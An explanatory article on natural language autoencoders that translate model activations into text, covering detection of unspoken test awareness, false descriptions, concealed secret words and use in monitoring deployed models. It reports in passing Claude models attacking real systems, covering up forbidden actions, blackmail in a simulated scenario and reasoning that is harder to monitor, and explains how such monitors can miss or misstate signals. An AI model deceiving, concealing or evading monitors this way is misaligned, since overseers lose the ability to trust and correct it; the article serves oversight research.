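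Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude recognised a test without mentioning it. The descriptions suggested this in 16 percent of tests for destructive actions while coding and 26 percent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would therefore wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts, so the difference between tests and ordinary use is more informative than either figure alone. The method can also miss awareness. In a simulated blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly said it was suspicious, apparently because the statement took up only a small part of a long response.

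Many of the specific claims in the descriptions were false. One included the false claim that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred over neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check them with other methods. These checks covered claims about the input text, which can be compared with the original. Auditors most need claims about what a model believes or intends, and nobody knows how often those are wrong.

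### Can false descriptions rebuild an activation?

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, a high score would be some assurance of their truth. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer consistently wrote "honest" where it now writes "deceptive", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading. If $\sigma$ is the swap, then

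$$\text{AR}\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(\text{AV}(h)))\bigr) = \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Every reconstruction would be the same as before, but a human reader would reach the opposite conclusion about the model. The proof shows that this is possible, not that training leads to it. The warm start makes such a complete swap unlikely.

An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows a less extreme version of the problem in practice. Researchers trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one with a warm start on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After the main training, the normal version explained 0.70 of the variance and the version started on false descriptions explained 0.68. But a judge model found only 7.6 percent of the normal version's claims plausible, meaning true of the text,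 down from 21 percent after the warm start. It found only 0.7 percent of the other version's claims plausible.

A likely explanation is that the descriptions still contained some correct clues. Even when Claude wrote false descriptions, it usually quoted the last words of the text accurately, and those words provide much of the information needed to identify the activation. A version trained on only the last paragraph of each description, which covers the final token, still explained 67% of the variance. The warm start also doesn't fully determine the descriptions. When the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence to every starting description, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information about the activation.

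The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the recipe it followed, so the percentages may not apply to the much larger autoencoders for Claude. But reconstruction scores are a poor guide to accuracy for those autoencoders too. Of Anthropic's three, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores throughout training but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information.

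Šekrst and Geld describe the problem as the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose that, according to a description, a state is active on words such as "sorry" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the mention of "sorry" alone, so the claim about the model's decision could be false or missing without much effect on the score. They apply the same objection to the tests of evaluation awareness. A state that represents artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would also be more active in tests than in ordinary conversations, even though it isn't a belief that a test is taking place.

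### Telling a true account from a false one

To measure how much a reader can learn from the autoencoder's descriptions, Denamganaï ran 96 logged ChatGPT conversations through Qwen2.5-7B and recorded its activations. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for, and then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A judge model had to pick the true account using only the autoencoder's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation.

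The true account beat 61.5 percent of the false ones. With a description from an unrelated conversation, it still beat 56.3 percent, because the wording of the accounts gave something away. The description therefore supplied

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\ \text{percent}$$

of the possible improvement. The figure was about 25 percent for a second model, Gemma 3 12B. A judge that read the conversation itself achieved 92 to 100 percent, depending on the wording. Yet the descriptions worked well for a different task. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the true one beat 86 percent of them, so the descriptions identified the conversation without giving its details reliably.

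The verbalizer may not cause all of this loss. A linear probe on the same activation achieved only 17 percent of the possible improvement, and about 5 percent when the true account was reworded. Many of the details may therefore be missing from that activation or hard to extract from it. The comparison also somewhat favors the judge that read the full conversation, because another judge had used that conversation to select the false accounts.

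The experiment with hints avoids this difficulty because the probe did find the information. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them achieved at most 8 percent of the possible improvement at telling whether the hint had caused the answer. An auditor would most want such a tool for facts like this, which the conversation alone doesn't reveal.

### Attempts to improve the method

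In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed both the input and the reward for an autoencoder on Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 of 550 training steps, a judge model also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The changes improved results on most of their tests, and the judge's reward made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, but mainly because they became vague.

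Some of the descriptions revealed information that the model couldn't report itself. Qwen3-8B guessed when a book was written, or a writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions presumably made information the model had already extracted easier to use. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could infer these facts far better from the text alone, so the benefit depends on what the model can already report.

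With longer training, the descriptions became better at naming the method the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem, then got worse, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may contribute too little to reconstruction to be included in a short description. One would expect this from a reward that favours strong features.

Bazzani and Mossing found that none of their changes helped to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï used a probe to find such information in two other models, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. However, the hints and questions were different, so the explanation may still hold for Qwen3-8B on Bazzani and Mossing's test. Training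 a probe on the activations from that test would help to settle this.

Comparing two versions of a model may be a more promising use. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and gave the difference to the verbalizer. They first checked that the verbalizer could handle such arithmetic by testing it on combinations such as king − man + woman. The expected word appeared in 80 to 87 percent of its descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did.

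They then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of these models. The most informative activations came from positions before the user's prompt, where the text was always the same, so the word can't have come from the prompt. For models with emergent misalignment, the method did better than one that used only outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

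### How developers use these tools

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

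Anthropic made this change partly because reading what models write may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also investigates why Claude models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, which often depends on finding out what the model represented when it acted.

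Anthropic now monitors deployed models using tools that translate activations into text. The computation required limits how much these tools can cover, because a natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions, but Bazzani and Mossing found that this can dilute a signal that appears at only one token. Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
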